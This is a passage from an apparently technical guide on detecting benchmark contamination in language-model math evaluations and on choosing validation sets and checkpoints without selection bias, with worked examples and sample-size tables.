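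The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of training. The MATH experiment repeated exact text during pretraining, which encourages memorization. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models that were already quite capable, using detailed reasoning that could teach a method. The risk from exact copies is therefore well supported for MATH-500. It is less certain whether reworded copies of some problems would also raise scores on the other problems, because the Olmo 3 study included no mathematics benchmarks.

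### Test questions labelled as training data

Even developers who document their data carefully can train on test questions by accident. In July 2026, a German research consortium released Soofi S, an open model with 30 billion parameters. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek et al., 2026) reports that the model's training data included a collection called QA-base, which was meant to contain reworded questions, in English and German, from the training portions of 25 benchmarks. QA-base made up about 0.05% of the data for the second training phase.

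The collection also contained reworded test questions from the science benchmark GPQA, including its Diamond subset. GPQA has no training portion. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the website that hosts GPQA labels all the questions "train" by default, and the consortium's software relied on that label. Outsiders found the problem after the release because the consortium had published its data. A full audit then found the same mistake with three other benchmarks, none of which the consortium had used to evaluate the model.

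The leak was not apparent from the scores. Accuracy on the affected GPQA tests rose from 32.3% to 43.4% during training without a sudden jump, and progress looked similar on other benchmarks. Before the leak was discovered, the consortium had reported a 9.6-point lead on GPQA-Diamond over Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture. Some of that lead may have come from the leaked questions, but the published scores aren't enough to determine how much.

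The consortium dropped GPQA from its evaluation and recalculated the averages for all 16 models it compared. Their ranking did not change. It now checks training data against the test questions themselves instead of relying on labels. The same check makes sense for the 4,500 MATH problems that are still labelled "test" although OpenAI moved them into its training set.

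## Testing a model whose training data cannot be inspected

When the training data is private, outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in the model itself. Some tests need only the model's answers, while others need its weights or token probabilities, which are unavailable for many closed models. A positive result may mean that the model has seen a particular problem, or only that it does better on familiar problems than on new ones.

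### Completing a problem from its opening words

The most direct test is to give a model the start of a benchmark problem and check whether it writes the rest. If it reproduces a long, distinctive ending word for word, the problem was almost certainly in its training data. The test works best on base models, which continue a text and have not yet been trained as chat models.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to Qwen2.5 models, a common starting point for RLVR research. Each model received the first 40%, 60% or 80% of a problem's text and continued it with greedy decoding, without the chat template (the fixed markers that structure a conversation). The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of the problem exactly from the first 60%.

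| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83 problems) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two sets appeared after the Qwen2.5 models, so they serve as a control. No model completed any of their 130 problems. If contest problems were predictable enough to complete without having been in the training data, Qwen2.5-Math-7B should have completed some of these too. In one MATH-500 example, Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It generated the rest of the original question, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and answered it correctly. Llama generated a different question about divisors.

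The test's results depend on how much of each problem the model sees. Given the first 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 65.8% of MATH-500, but it also completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, and Llama completed three. AIME problems have stock endings that are easy to guess. Guessing is much harder from the first 40% of the text, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B still completed 39.2% of MATH-500, compared with 0.6% for Llama.

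Wu and colleagues also counted how often the continuation contained the right final answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 72.2% of MATH-500 correctly when given the full problems, 63.8% when given the first 80% of the text, 53.6% with 60% and 41.2% with 40%. On AIME 2024 it scored 13.3% whether it was given the whole problem or only the first 40%.

The Llama base model is a poor comparison for these answers because it hardly solved any problems in this format. It got 2.4% of MATH-500 problems right from the first 60% of the text and 1.6% from the full text. The instruction-tuned Llama is a more informative comparison, since its accuracy was 43.6% with the full text and 15.0% without the last 40% of each problem. It therefore kept about a third of its score, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three quarters.

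A model that correctly answers a partial problem may have recalled the rest of the question and then solved it, rather than remembered the answer. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6%. It would have answered about 39% if it had solved only the problems whose text it completed exactly, at its usual rate of 72%. It may have remembered some answers as well as the questions, or the problems it remembered may have been easier than average. Some questions can also be answered without their last words.

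The test therefore shows that a benchmark leaked, but not how many points the leak added, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B would have solved some of the remembered problems anyway. Wu and colleagues also ran a reward experiment on newly generated arithmetic, and they advise caution with any result for Qwen on MATH-500.

The newer Qwen3 base models gave similar results. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models completed the text of 21.8%, 32.0% and 43.6% of the problems, so larger models had memorized more. None completed any AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench problem when given the same share of the text.

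The chat models in the Qwen3 family did much worse at completion. Qwen3-14B completed only 7.4% of MATH-500, and its rate on the AMC problems was zero, compared with 48.2% for its base model. The chat model was built from that base model, so its training history included the same problems, but later training had made it less likely to reproduce them. The prompt format can also hide memorization. When Wu and colleagues added the chat template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on 60% prompts fell from 53.6% to 20.2%.

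### Comparing old problems with new ones

Evaluators can compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its release. This requires only the model's answers, so it also works for closed models. If the new problems are equally hard, a lower score on them suggests that the old score was inflated.

A model may score higher on old problems than on new ones for several reasons. The old problems may have been in its training data, or the developers may have chosen checkpoints and settings by their score on the old benchmark. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck et al., 2025) counts both as contamination. The model may also have trained on very similar problems. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a model that has seen 10,000 GSM8K-style questions and may solve the next one by following a familiar pattern, even if that exact question never leaked.

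Balunovic and colleagues tested models on mathematics contests shortly after they took place, with four answers per problem. They also compared scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using human results to adjust for any change in difficulty. If the top 10% of contestants solved two fewer problems in the second year, a model at that level should drop by about the same amount. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than expected after this adjustment, and QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model, scored about 40 points higher.

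The gap was much smaller on the Harvard–MIT tournament, HMMT, which is less well known, so its problems are less likely to be in training data. That supports contamination as the explanation, because a general weakness on 2025 problems should have shown up in both contests.

The human adjustment is only approximate, because problems that are hard for people are not always hard for models. The contests are also small. For a model at 70% accuracy, the difference between its scores on two 30-problem contests can have a standard error of up to 12 points from the choice of problems alone. A 10-point gap for one model is therefore weak evidence. Finding the same gap in many models helps less than it might seem to, because they were all tested on the same two contests and the same chance differences between the problems affect all their scores. The 40-point gap for QwQ-Preview-32B is too large to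 be explained by the choice of problems.

A new contest can also contain old problems. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web with OpenAI's Deep Research tool and found that similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT 2025 problem were online before the contests. Most were among the easier problems, and the researchers concluded that the overlap did not affect the overall results. But eight problems are more than a quarter of the 30 in AIME 2025. If a model could solve six of them without help and solved the other two only because it had seen the online versions, its score would be 6.7 points higher.

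AIME 2025 was new to Qwen2.5, but developers of later models have had time to train on it. For this reason, Balunovic and colleagues mark every model released after the contest it is tested on.

### A larger set of dated problems

*Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation* (Mahdavi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reduced the noise by using thousands of problems from Art of Problem Solving, a web forum for competition mathematics. Its benchmark, LiveAoPSBench, records when each problem was posted and has 5,216 problems from 2023 and 3,863 from the first eight months of 2024. Language models extracted the answers from forum discussions, and human checkers judged 92% of a sample to be correct.

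All 18 models in the detailed results scored lower on the 2024 problems. Mahdavi and colleagues report declines of 2.4% to 23.6% over 18 months. These appear to be relative declines, because the smallest matches Qwen2.5-Math-7B's fall from 34.9% to 34.0%. The drops between the two years were 0.8 to 3.0 percentage points.

Changes in difficulty could easily produce drops of that size. Qwen2.5-Math-72B's score fell from 42.0% on problems from 2023 to 40.6% on those from 2024, but it scored 35.4% on problems from September 2023 and 46.2% on those from October. Most models did unusually well on the March 2024 problems, which suggests that those were easier. The benchmark's difficulty labels aren't precise enough to show whether difficulty changed, because they come from forum categories such as "High School" and "College", and a hard high school problem can be harder than an easy college one.

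Some evidence also points to contamination. Mahdavi and colleagues searched a public training set, Numina, for ten-word sequences that also appeared in the forum problems. The share of problems with a match fell from 13.2% in early 2023 to 6.9% in mid-2024. The yearly average fell by about four percentage points. If having seen a problem raised accuracy on it by 25 points, a four-point fall in overlap would lower the total score by one point, which is most of the drop for some models.

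A drop in scores that begins at a model's own training cutoff would be stronger evidence of contamination than a gradual decline across all models. Harder problems would lower every model's scores starting in the same month, whereas contamination should make scores start to drop at different times for models with different cutoffs.

The old and new tests also have to measure the same skill. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares public benchmarks with private tests generated from new research papers. In the private tests, a model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill in missing sentences or choose the next passage. These tests leave out passages with many formulas. The paper's measure of overestimation is based on the difference between the public and private scores, divided by their sum. A model that is better at solving equations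 than at ordering sentences would therefore seem to have an inflated mathematics score, even if no benchmark questions had leaked into its training data.

### Changing the numbers or the conditions

Another approach, which also needs only the model's answers, is to alter known problems so that a memorized answer is wrong. A large drop in score on altered versions of equal difficulty shows that the model depends on the original problems. But a model that never saw the originals will also score lower if the altered versions are harder.

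*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) made this difference in difficulty part of its design. Mathematically trained PhD students wrote two versions of each of 279 problems from MATH's hardest level, both with new answers. The original method still works on the simple version. The hard version looks almost the same as the original problem, but a small change makes the original method fail.

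| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

Every model scores much lower on the hard versions, but these drops provide little evidence about contamination. Huang and colleagues interpret them as a sign that the problems are more difficult.

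The simple versions provide a better test, and the results for MetaMath-13B show that it can work. Its developers trained it on questions derived from MATH's training set. It scored 32.3% on original problems from that set but only 7.3% on their simple versions. On problems from MATH's test set, it scored 5.2% on the originals and 7.8% on the simple versions. Changing the details lowered its accuracy only on problems from the training set, as one would expect from memorization.

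The set includes only 115 of MATH's test problems, and the results on them are inconclusive for most other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved eight fewer simple versions than originals, while Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, solved eight more.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved 67 of the 115 originals and 62 of the simple versions. This drop is small, given that the model's base version could complete over half of MATH-500 from memory. The model may have been able to solve most of the remembered problems anyway, and training on the originals may also have taught it methods that work on close variants. In either case, a model can remember a problem's text and still do nearly as well on a changed version.

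Wrong answers can be better evidence of memorization than the size of a drop in accuracy. One MATH problem seats ten people at a round table, picks three at random and asks for the chance that they sit next to each other, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a set order and each speaker must sit next to the previous one, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten failures, it reduced the new problem to the old one and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues also read 20 errors each from o1-mini and Claude, and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to memorization. These percentages include errors where the model reused a familiar method that didn't apply, and it could have learned that method from other problems without seeing the benchmark.

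### Generating many versions of a problem

*VAR-MATH* (2025) turns contest problems into templates by replacing fixed numbers with variables, then automatically produces new versions by filling in different values. This worked for 37 of 40 problems from AMC 2023, 24 of 30 from AIME 2024 and 25 of 30 from AIME 2025, with about five versions of each. When AIME scores on the original and new versions are compared, the original score should come from only the 24 or 25 problems with templates, because the others may be easier or harder.

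The same scoring rule also has to apply to the original problems and their variants. Suppose a model has an independent 80% chance of solving each of five versions of a problem. It will solve all five only 33% of the time. If a researcher compared that figure with ordinary accuracy on the originals, the model would appear to lose 47 points without having memorized anything.

In *Putnam-AXIOM*, Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) created variants of 100 problems from the Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. They reworded the problems, changed numbers in 37, and renamed variables without changing numbers in the other 63. All 19 models did worse on the variants. The drop for o1-preview, the best model, is 19.6 percentage points in the paper's summary but 17% in its results section. The objection that variants may be harder than the originals is weaker here than for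 the hard versions of MATH problems, since calling a variable w instead of x doesn't make the mathematics harder.

To check the test, they also deliberately contaminated a model by training it on the original problems. This raised its score from 23% to 80% on the originals and from 12% to 33% on the variants. The gap between the two scores grew from 11 to 47 points, so the test clearly detected the contamination.

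However, training on the originals raised accuracy by 57 points on the originals and 21 on the variants, so the gap grew by only 36 points and understated the effect on the originals. The score on a set of variants may also be inflated. But in the experiment with MATH problems in pretraining data, changing the problems removed the whole advantage. How much a leak helps with variants probably depends on the kind of training, so researchers can't use the gap as a direct estimate of inflation.

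### Looking for memorization in probabilities and internal states

Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on, so several detectors look for benchmark problems to which a model assigns unusually high probabilities. But a problem may also get a high probability because its wording is common. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) cites evidence that such signals may become much less informative when a model has trained on as much text as modern pretraining uses.

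*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) checks its benchmarks for contamination with a method called CoDeC, which measures the probability a model assigns to a benchmark item, first alone and then after other examples from the same benchmark. The examples should help the model predict an unfamiliar item by showing the benchmark's usual style, but they may help little or even interfere if the model already knows the benchmark. The contamination score is the share of items whose probability falls when the examples are added. It describes the benchmark as a whole and can't prove that any one problem leaked.

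Contamination is also harder to detect when a model reasons before answering, because it can work towards a memorized answer through steps that look like a real solution. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) therefore makes models answer without intermediate steps and compares their accuracy on the benchmark and on reference problems. It treats a much lower score on the reference problems as a sign of contamination, and reports such signs in many open and closed models. The comparison again depends on the two sets being equally hard.

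### How detectors fare on reasoning models

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately trained models on benchmark questions and tested whether ten detectors could detect it. They used six benchmarks, including both AIME contests, AMC 2023, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. For each benchmark, they trained on a random half of the questions and held out the other half.

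The detectors were scored by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen leaked question a higher contamination score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%. The detectors had to work from the model's own answers, since outsiders don't normally have the worked solutions used in training.

In the first experiment, Wang and colleagues added the leaked questions, with solutions from a stronger reasoning model, to the supervised fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's average score was 47.2%, compared with 38.4% after fine-tuning on clean data alone. They then applied reinforcement learning on clean problems. In the second experiment, they fine-tuned four finished reasoning models on only the leaked questions as a last step. The table gives the AUROC of six detectors, averaged over the benchmarks. The last column also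 averages over the four models.

| Detector | What it looks at | After leaked fine-tuning | After later reinforcement learning | Leak as the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | Probability compared with a reference model | 89.1% | 80.1% | 60.4% |
| Loss | Average improbability of the text | 75.5% | 61.3% | 58.3% |
| Min-K% | The least probable tokens | 75.0% | 61.3% | 58.1% |
| Max-K% | The most probable tokens | 69.8% | 52.4% | 54.9% |
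| CDD | Similarity of repeated answers | 55.8% | 55.3% | 52.0% |
| Verbatim | Completion of partial text | 52.8% | 52.2% | 53.1% |

The other four detectors scored between 50% and 66% before reinforcement learning, and none did better than about 60% afterwards. LiRA did best, but it assumes access to data like the model's training data, which outsiders may not have. Results for a single AIME are also very noisy. With 15 leaked and 15 unseen questions, the AUROC of random guessing has a standard error of about 11 points.

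The completion test performed close to chance even before reinforcement learning, although it had worked well on Qwen's base models. One likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model to produce the solution, not the question. A model contaminated at this stage could learn the answers without being able to complete the problem statements.

Reinforcement learning made the contamination harder to detect but did not remove its benefit. The contaminated model still averaged 45.6% afterwards, five points more than a model trained only on clean data in both stages. Longer training made detection even harder, and after 156 steps on 10,000 clean problems, the detection methods Loss, Min-K% and Max-K% performed close to random guessing.

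Wang and colleagues traced much of this effect to clipping, a common safeguard in reinforcement learning that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. When they removed it, the Loss detector's AUROC stayed at 73.3% instead of falling to 61.3%. According to their analysis, training with clipping raises the model's confidence in correct answers more on unseen questions than on leaked ones, which narrows the confidence gap that detectors rely on. More supervised fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the leak.

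Leaking benchmark questions during reinforcement learning had less effect on scores in these short runs. After clean fine-tuning, the Qwen model scored 39.7% when benchmark questions were added, compared with 40.5% for clean problems. The same change raised a Llama model's score from 35.4% to 37.6%.

In the second experiment, the leaks raised the four models' average scores by 2.7 to 11.8 points but were hard to detect. Training on half of a benchmark also made the models more confident on the other half, probably because they had learned ways of reasoning that applied to both. A detector that relies on higher confidence on leaked questions can't distinguish the two halves if confidence rises equally on both.

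Detectors that examine a model's internal states may work better than those that use only its outputs. *LaRA* (2026) compares activity patterns across a model's layers on different problems to identify which ones were used in its reinforcement learning. It improves AUROC by up to 9.6% over the best earlier output-based method and finds up to 3.5 times as many leaked problems at a 5% false positive rate. It requires access to the weights, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed model.

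### What a negative result is worth

The value of a negative result depends on how often the test catches real leaks. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that a benchmark leaked, and uses a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the test catches 90% of leaks, a negative result lowers the chance of a leak from 50% to about 10%. If it catches only 10% of leaks, the chance falls only to 49%.

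If a base model fails a completion test, that is reasonable evidence that its pretraining data did not contain many exact copies of the problems, but weak evidence about reworded copies. The same failure is much weaker evidence for a chat or reasoning model, as the results for Qwen3-14B and its base model show. Similar scores on old and new problems are more reassuring, because they limit how much any kind of leak could have helped. But with two 30-problem contests, that limit is often larger than the improvement a paper claims.

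Wang and colleagues recommend that developers release more intermediate checkpoints. A checkpoint saved before reinforcement learning would let outsiders test the model while the signs of leaked fine-tuning data are still strong.

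## Building a validation set and choosing the checkpoint

A researcher choosing a checkpoint needs validation problems that appear in neither the reported suite nor the training data. Overlap with the reported suite inflates the reported scores. A leak into the training data doesn't inflate them, but it can lead to a worse choice, because later checkpoints have been trained more on the leaked problems and may score higher on the validation set without being better at mathematics.

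The validation problems should also match the reported ones in difficulty and format, and there should be enough of them to distinguish checkpoints that perform almost equally well. No public source fully meets all these requirements.

### Where to get the problems

MATH's 7,500 training problems are the most convenient source of validation problems, with known answers and labels for subject and difficulty. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding et al., 2026) uses 300 of them, from levels 3 and 4, plus 300 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The models in the paper trained on questions they generated themselves, so the MATH problems were free for validation. With an 8-billion-parameter model, validation accuracy peaked in the fifth of seven rounds in all three runs. The average on five reported math benchmarks also peaked in that round, at 72.3%, and fell to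 71.4% by the seventh.

Many training sets contain MATH's training problems, often reworded. A researcher who uses some of these problems for validation must first remove them and their variants from the training data.

The 4,500 MATH test problems outside MATH-500 match that benchmark most closely, but they need the same screening.

Recent competitions offer harder problems that are less likely to be in the training data. However, there are few such competitions, and one used for validation can't also be used for testing. Older contests are riskier. *KACE* validates on 45 problems from earlier AIME contests, which may well be in its language model's training data. The method doesn't change the model's weights, so its own training can't have added to any contamination.

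Splitting MATH-500 in half provides 250 validation problems of the same kind as the test problems. For a model scoring 80%, the standard error on the other half is 2.5 pp, compared with 1.8 pp on the full benchmark. The score is also no longer directly comparable with other papers' results. Researchers can use all 500 problems by swapping the halves, as Chang and colleagues did, and averaging the two held-out scores. But the selected checkpoint may change when the halves are swapped, so the average describes the selection procedure rather than any one model. Half of an AIME is only 15 problems, too few for validation or testing.

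Another option is to generate validation text. *SuperValid* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to extract concepts from benchmark questions, find related web text and rewrite it as new questions with solutions. It proposes choosing models and deciding when to stop training based on the loss on this text, which measures how improbable the text is under a model. MATH is one of the sources, so the text is not fully independent of MATH-500, although lucky answers to the original problems can't lower the loss. A larger problem is that benchmark scores predicted from the loss had a typical error of about 4 pp across the models tested. The error may be smaller within one training run, but checkpoints there often differ by only 1 or 2 pp.

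A researcher can also avoid selection by keeping the last checkpoint or fixing a step in advance. This requires no validation problems and causes no selection bias, and it did not measurably reduce accuracy in the fine-tuning runs of Chang and colleagues. The main risk is that the model gets worse before the run ends. The researcher must also fix the step without looking at benchmark scores, because if a step is chosen for doing best on MATH-500 in an earlier, similar run, some of that run's luck can carry over to the new one.

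### A worked example: CriticOPD

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* combines two of these sources. In its method, CriticOPD, the teacher model points out errors in the student's wrong solutions, and the student then rewrites those solutions. The paper compares CriticOPD with ten other training methods on six math benchmarks.

Screening the 4,500 MATH problems left 3,196, and the researchers drew 500 of these at random. They added all 153 problems from four 2025 competitions: BRUMO, CMIMC, SMT and the February HMMT. They decided against using the 2022 and 2023 AIME contests because 54 of the 60 problems were in the training data.

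Each checkpoint answered every MATH problem four times and every competition problem eight times, for a total of 3,224 answers. This is about a fifth of the number needed for the six reported benchmarks. The validation score is the average of the MATH accuracy and the competition accuracy, so one competition problem counts more than three times as much as one MATH problem.

Validation used the same prompt, answer checker, sampling settings and limit of 32,768 tokens per answer as the final tests. The token limit alone can change which model looks better. In the final tests, CriticOPD's larger student beat OPD, the standard version of the method, by 4.6 points. When the researchers counted answers longer than about 16,000 tokens as wrong, the lead shrank to 0.3 points, and at about 8,000 tokens OPD was ahead. CriticOPD's student writes longer solutions, so a short limit in validation would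 have penalized it for answer lengths that the final tests allow.

The researchers saved a checkpoint every 20 steps and at the end of training, then kept the one with the highest validation score, or the earlier one if two tied. They chose the step using one seed for each method and student size, then trained two more seeds to that step and reported the average of all three.

The validation set seems large enough for this purpose. Suppose a model solves 88% of the MATH part and 35% of the competition part, checkpoint scores have a correlation of 0.8, and sampled answers account for four fifths of the noise in the difference between two scores, as in the earlier examples. That difference then has a standard error of about 0.7 pp, and a checkpoint that is truly 1 pp better will score higher about nine times in ten.

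### Which of these scores are free of selection bias

The validation set shares no known problems with the six benchmarks, so lucky answers during validation can't raise any seed's test scores. But a model's true accuracy rises and falls a little during training, and the rule favours a step at which the first seed was doing unusually well. That seed's test score is a fair measure of its own checkpoint, but it may be slightly higher than a new run stopped at the same step would achieve. The other two seeds don't have this advantage, so only a third of any excess enters the three-seed average.

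In the published results for the larger student, selection doesn't appear to have inflated CriticOPD's lead over OPD. CriticOPD averaged 54.57% on the six benchmarks with the first seed, which was used for selection, and its three-seed average of 54.65% implies about 54.7% for the other two. OPD scored 50.18% with the first seed and about 50.0% with the other two. CriticOPD's lead was therefore 4.4 points with the first seed and 4.7 points with the others.

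On this student, CriticOPD had only two candidate checkpoints because its training stopped at step 40, while a method trained for the full 139 steps had seven. When the checkpoint is chosen using separate validation problems, the extra candidates improve the chance of finding a good one without inflating the score.

Some of the paper's other comparisons are less reliable. The researchers changed one component of CriticOPD at a time to find out which parts matter, but they stopped every variant at step 40, the step they had chosen for the full method. This puts any variant that would have done better at another step at a disadvantage. They also tried different limits on the length and number of the teacher's criticisms. The default settings had the best average on the six test benchmarks, 53.7% compared with 53.3% for the closest alternatives. If the researchers used those scores to choose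 the defaults, the main results contain some selection bias that the careful choice of checkpoint doesn't remove.

For an Olmo 3 student, the researchers reused the steps chosen for the larger Qwen student for all but four methods. The exceptions included CriticOPD, which moved from step 40 to 60, and OPD, which moved from 80 to 60. Reusing a step avoids selection on the new run, but each exception is a new choice that avoids selection bias only if the researchers made it before seeing the new test scores.

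### Changing checkpoint only for a clear difference

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score lets a lead of one correct answer decide the choice. *ThinkBit* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) uses a stricter rule. The method compresses language models by storing each weight in about two bits instead of 16, and it produces two candidates, a recalibrated checkpoint and a retrained one. Recalibration adjusts only the scaling factors of the compressed weights, while retraining also changes the weights themselves.

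Both candidates answer the same 313 MATH training problems four times each. The problems come from levels 3 to 5 and appear in neither MATH-500 nor the training prompts. For each problem, Sukthanker and Cameron subtract one candidate's accuracy from the other's. If the candidates were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other, so the test flips the signs of the differences at random 20,000 times. The p-value is the share of those repetitions in which the total is at least as large as the observed one.

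If p is 0.05 or less, they keep the more accurate candidate. Otherwise they keep the smaller file, or the recalibrated checkpoint if the files are the same size. The table shows decisions between files of equal size, with accuracy on the selection problems and on MATH-500. The last three rows come from longer training that included complete reasoning examples, and those decisions used 500 selection problems.

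| Model | Recalibrated | Retrained | p | MATH-500, recalibrated | MATH-500, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 27.6% | 21.9% | under 0.001 | 46.7% | 42.0% |
| 14B | 87.5% | 83.3% | under 0.001 | 92.7% | 90.5% |
| 1.7B, reasoning examples | 45.0% | 63.1% | under 0.001 | 55.6% | 73.0% |
| 8B, reasoning examples | 86.2% | 88.3% | 0.005 | 89.3% | 92.2% |
| 14B, reasoning examples | 91.9% | 92.7% | 0.16 | 94.4% | 94.8% |

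The candidate that led on the selection problems also led on MATH-500 every time. However, the training data included MetaMathQA, which was partly made by rewording MATH's training problems. The training data may therefore have contained reworded copies of some selection problems, even though it did not contain the original wording.

In the last row, the difference was not significant and the files were the same size, so under the rule, the recalibrated checkpoint was the one to keep. Sukthanker and Cameron kept the retrained one because its average was higher. Their choice was sensible on the validation evidence alone. With 313 problems, the difference between their candidates has a standard error of about 1.2 pp. A candidate that is truly 2 pp better will score higher about 95% of the time but pass the significance test only about 40%. If the candidates are equally convenient, taking the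 higher score gives the better model on average. The stricter rule makes sense when the default has another advantage, such as a smaller file. But departing from a stated rule makes it harder for readers to be sure that test scores didn't influence the decision.

For an ordinary training run, the natural default is to keep the last checkpoint unless an earlier one is clearly better. The significance level then has to account for the number of earlier checkpoints tested. If 19 earlier checkpoints are all exactly as good as the last one, and each is tested against it separately at the 5% level, the chance that at least one appears significantly better is about 20%. A simple remedy is to pick the best earlier checkpoint on half of the validation problems and test only that one against the last checkpoint on the other half.

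### How many problems are enough

The number of problems needed depends on the size of the difference and on whether the researcher wants to choose the better checkpoint or show that it is better. Let d be the true difference in accuracy and V the variance of the difference between the two checkpoints' results on one problem. Then

n = 1.64 × V / d²

problems give a 90% chance that the better checkpoint scores higher. To have an 80% chance of a significant difference at the usual 5% level, replace 1.64 with 7.85.

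If two checkpoints each have accuracy p and answer different problems, V = 2p(1−p). If they answer the same problems once and their results have correlation ρ, V = 2p(1−p)(1−ρ), because pairing removes the variance they share. The table uses an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.8. For repeated answers, it is again based on the assumption that sampling accounts for four fifths of the variance in the paired difference.

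| Design | Choose correctly, 1 pp | Choose correctly, 2 pp | Show a difference, 1 pp | Show a difference, 2 pp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different problems, one answer | 5,300 | 1,300 | 25,100 | 6,300 |
| Same problems, one answer | 1,050 | 260 | 5,000 | 1,260 |
| Same problems, 4 answers | 420 | 105 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Same problems, 16 answers | 260 | 65 | 1,260 | 310 |

Pairing cuts the required number of problems by a factor of five. Researchers get this benefit automatically when they rank checkpoints by their scores on one validation set. They lose it if they compare two checkpoints' error bars as though the scores were independent, and they then need the larger numbers in the first row.

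The ThinkBit experiments suggest that a validation set can need more problems than the table shows. The table assumes that the per-problem difference between two candidates has a standard deviation of 16 pp, but the published error intervals imply 16 to 25 pp when each candidate answers each problem four times. With that range, detecting a 2 pp difference would take about 500 to 1,200 problems, and detecting a 1 pp difference would take 2,000 to 5,000. With 313 problems, the test can reliably detect only differences of about 2.6 to 4 pp. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run may need fewer problems because they are probably more alike than two versions of a compressed model.

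A set of 500 problems with four answers each is therefore a reasonable size for choosing between two checkpoints, but too small to prove an improvement of 1 percentage point. The 3,196 screened MATH problems would be enough to prove it under the table's assumptions. Four answers to each would require generating about 12,800 answers per checkpoint, so a researcher might use the full set only for the last two or three candidates.

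Choosing with a much smaller set is close to guesswork. KACE uses 45 AIME problems to choose settings such as the number of learning rounds. At an accuracy of about 60%, with one result per problem and a correlation of 0.8 between two settings' results, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 4.6 pp. A setting that is truly 2 pp better would score higher only two times in three.

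### When the validation set is too easy

Even with a large, clean validation set, you can still choose a checkpoint that does poorly on hard problems. A model with 95% accuracy misses only 25 of 500 problems, which leaves little room to distinguish good checkpoints from very good ones. Results for three compressed versions of the same 14-billion-parameter model show this problem.

| Checkpoint | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME |
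|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated | 87.7% | 92.7% | 46.5% |
| Recalibrated, reasoning examples | 88.2% | 94.4% | 53.5% |
| Retrained, reasoning examples | 87.3% | 94.8% | 57.7% |

A researcher who validated on GSM8K's grade-school problems would choose the second checkpoint and lose about four points on the AIME. The first checkpoint also scores higher than the third on GSM8K, but 11 points lower on the AIME. MATH-500 ranks all three in the same order as the AIME, but the first and third are only 2.1 points apart on it. Difficulty may not be the only reason GSM8K ranks them differently, since Sukthanker and Cameron ran it without the chat format and long reasoning they used for the other two tests.

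Validating on the wrong type of task can mislead in the same way. Retraining the 1.7-billion-parameter model on ordinary data raised its average on seven language and knowledge tests from 51.5% to 54.6%, while its MATH-500 score fell from 47.5% to 43.0%. Those seven tests use the probabilities the model assigns to short answers, so they don't measure whether it can finish a long solution. The share of MATH-500 solutions it finished fell from 88.0% to 69.6%.

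Adding a few hard problems doesn't help much if every problem counts equally. Suppose checkpoint A solves 96% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones, while B solves 95% and 36%. If a tenth of the validation problems are hard, A leads 89.4% to 89.1%. If the easy and hard parts have equal weight, B leads 65.5% to 63.0%.

CriticOPD's validation score weights its component datasets equally, which suits its reported results because AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 make up half of its six-benchmark average. However, this weighting makes the score noisier. Under the earlier assumptions, counting all 653 problems equally would reduce the standard error of a difference between checkpoints from 0.7 to about 0.5 percentage points. Sampling more answers to each competition problem would recover some of that precision, but adding new competition problems would help more.

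### Keeping whole benchmarks out of development

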